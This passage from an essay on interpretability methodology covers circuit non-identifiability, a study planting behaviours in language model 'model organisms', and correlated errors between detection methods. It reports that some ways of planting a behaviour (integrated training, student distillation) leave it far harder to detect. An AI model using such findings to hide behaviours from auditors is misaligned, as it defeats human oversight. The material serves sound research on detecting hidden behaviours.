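A known network can also show that the usual tests don't single out one explanation. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when the available evidence fits several values of it equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example. An input X is 0 or 1, two units A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Suppose we test a circuit by setting everything outside it to zero:

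| Circuit | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither unit | 0 | 0 | No |
| A only | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| B only | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | Yes |

Preferring the smallest circuit leaves both A and B as candidates, and nothing about the network favours one over the other. A search program that always examines A first would return A on every run, and two such programs would agree perfectly. This stability and agreement would come from the search order, and the circuit returned would omit half the mechanism. If the second program started with B, the two would disagree even though each circuit passed the test.

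A different intervention distinguishes between the circuits. Setting A to 1 makes the real network output 1 whatever X is. The circuit containing only B predicts that the output will still equal X, which is wrong when X = 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, which leaves only the circuit with both units. More runs or more methods that use the original test would not have excluded the other two.

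The problem also occurs in less simple cases. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues searched small networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations, including for random networks, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. Many circuits remained even after they required each one to be faithful and of minimal size. This happened both when they started from a circuit and interpreted it, and when they started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. Larger networks probably have more redundant pathways, but nobody can search them exhaustively, and researchers may not know which intervention would distinguish two candidate explanations.

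### The way a behaviour was planted

Results on artificial networks are useful for ordinary models only if the methods behave similarly on both. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this with model organisms, language models trained to show a chosen behaviour. The three behaviours were repeating false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military contexts.

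Szablewski and colleagues planted each behaviour in several ways. They trained some models on documents that contained it, some on example conversations, and some on pairs of better and worse answers. Most models received this training after the original model was complete, but for the "integrated" version the researchers repeated a stage of the original training with altered data. They made 61 models from two small language models, then trained a further 96 "student" models on the outputs of other models. Within each group, they adjusted the training so that the models showed the behaviour about equally often. Otherwise, a method might succeed on some models simply because the behaviour was more obvious in them.

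They then looked for the behaviours with four methods. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Steering means adding a direction to the activations and examining how the text changes. The logit lens translates activations into likely words, and the Jacobian lens corrects that translation for differences between layers. In the main tests, they applied all four to differences between the altered model and the original.

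The way a behaviour was planted had a large effect on how often it was identified. Activation oracles identified it 41.1 per cent of the time in directly trained models, 16.3 per cent in students that had learned from those models, and 10.8 per cent in integrated models. The ranking of training methods also varied with the behaviour, the interpretability method and the original language model. An error rate measured on one set of models with planted behaviours may therefore be far too low for another set, and both sets' error rates may be wrong for a model whose behaviour nobody planted.

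The results also suggest that different methods tend to miss the same behaviours. Activation oracles and steering generally had their lowest or second-lowest scores on the integrated models, and students were harder to interpret with the other methods too. If several methods find nothing in a model, their agreement may mean only that the behaviour arose in a way that is hard for all of them to detect. Comparison with the original model generally helped, but an ordinary model may have no suitable counterpart to compare it with.

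Stability was no better as a sign of success. Szablewski and colleagues retrained the cake models with the data in different orders and found that the interpretability scores usually changed very little. But the methods did poorly on this behaviour overall, so many of the stable results were failures.

The training technique can also favour one type of method, as it probably did in InterpBench. Gupta and colleagues noticed that their networks had very small gradients, which may explain why some gradient-based methods performed badly. They describe the benchmark as a worst case and say that methods that fail on it will not give faithful results on the most advanced language models. But a method that failed because of the unusual gradients might still give faithful results on those models.

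### Measuring how often errors coincide

The benchmarks score single methods or averages of several, so they don't show how often two methods are wrong about the same claim. Two earlier results compare stability with correctness more directly, and neither shows that stability is a dependable guide to correctness. On simple models with known explanations, LIME was the least stable of three methods but the most accurate. On artificial data, Song and colleagues' SAEs recovered the known directions almost perfectly but agreed less well with one another.

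A direct test would use networks with known answers and record every method's verdict on every claim. In a network with a known circuit, for example, each connection gives one claim: that it belongs to the circuit. The experimenter fixes the rule for counting a score as support in advance, runs each method separately, and repeats each run with small changes to the prompts or settings. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

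| Result | Out of 1,000 true claims | Out of 1,000 false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Method A supports the claim | 900 | 100 |
| Method B supports the claim | 900 | 100 |
| Both support it | 820 | 50 |
| A supports it, and still does after the changes | 810 | 80 |

If the methods made their errors independently, they would both support about 10 of the false claims (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1). They support 50, so errors coincide five times as often as independence predicts. The table also gives the value of each kind of robustness:

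- Support from A alone multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 900/100, or 9.
- Support from both methods multiplies them by 820/50, or 16.4. Independent methods would have given 81.
- Stable support from A multiplies them by 810/80, or about 10.1.

For a claim with a prior probability of 0.5, these figures give probabilities of 0.90, 0.94 and 0.91. Agreement helps more than stability in this example, but much less than it would if the methods were independent. With real measurements, stability could help more, for instance if the methods were close variants and one of them had a lot of sampling noise.

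The false claims in the test should include plausible errors, such as crediting Zhou and colleagues' uninformative articles, which look exactly like the informative ones. Most methods can probably reject the claim that a connection matters when it does nothing, so a test full of such claims would make the methods look both accurate and independent. Random networks could supply more false claims, but they can't show how often two methods miss a mechanism that exists.

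The experimenter also needs many networks, because thousands of connections in one network may share the same peculiarity. For the same reason, she should estimate uncertainty by resampling whole networks rather than individual connections. She should also report results separately for each way of planting the mechanism, since two methods can make the same errors simply because some networks are harder for both. Suppose two methods each support 2 per cent of false claims in one type of network and 18 per cent in another, and their errors are independent within each type. Across equal numbers of both types, each method has an error rate of 10 per cent, but they make the same error (0.02² + 0.18²)/2 = 1.64 per cent of the time, rather than the 1 per cent expected if their errors were independent overall. A researcher who doesn't know which type her own model resembles should use the 1.64 per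 cent figure.
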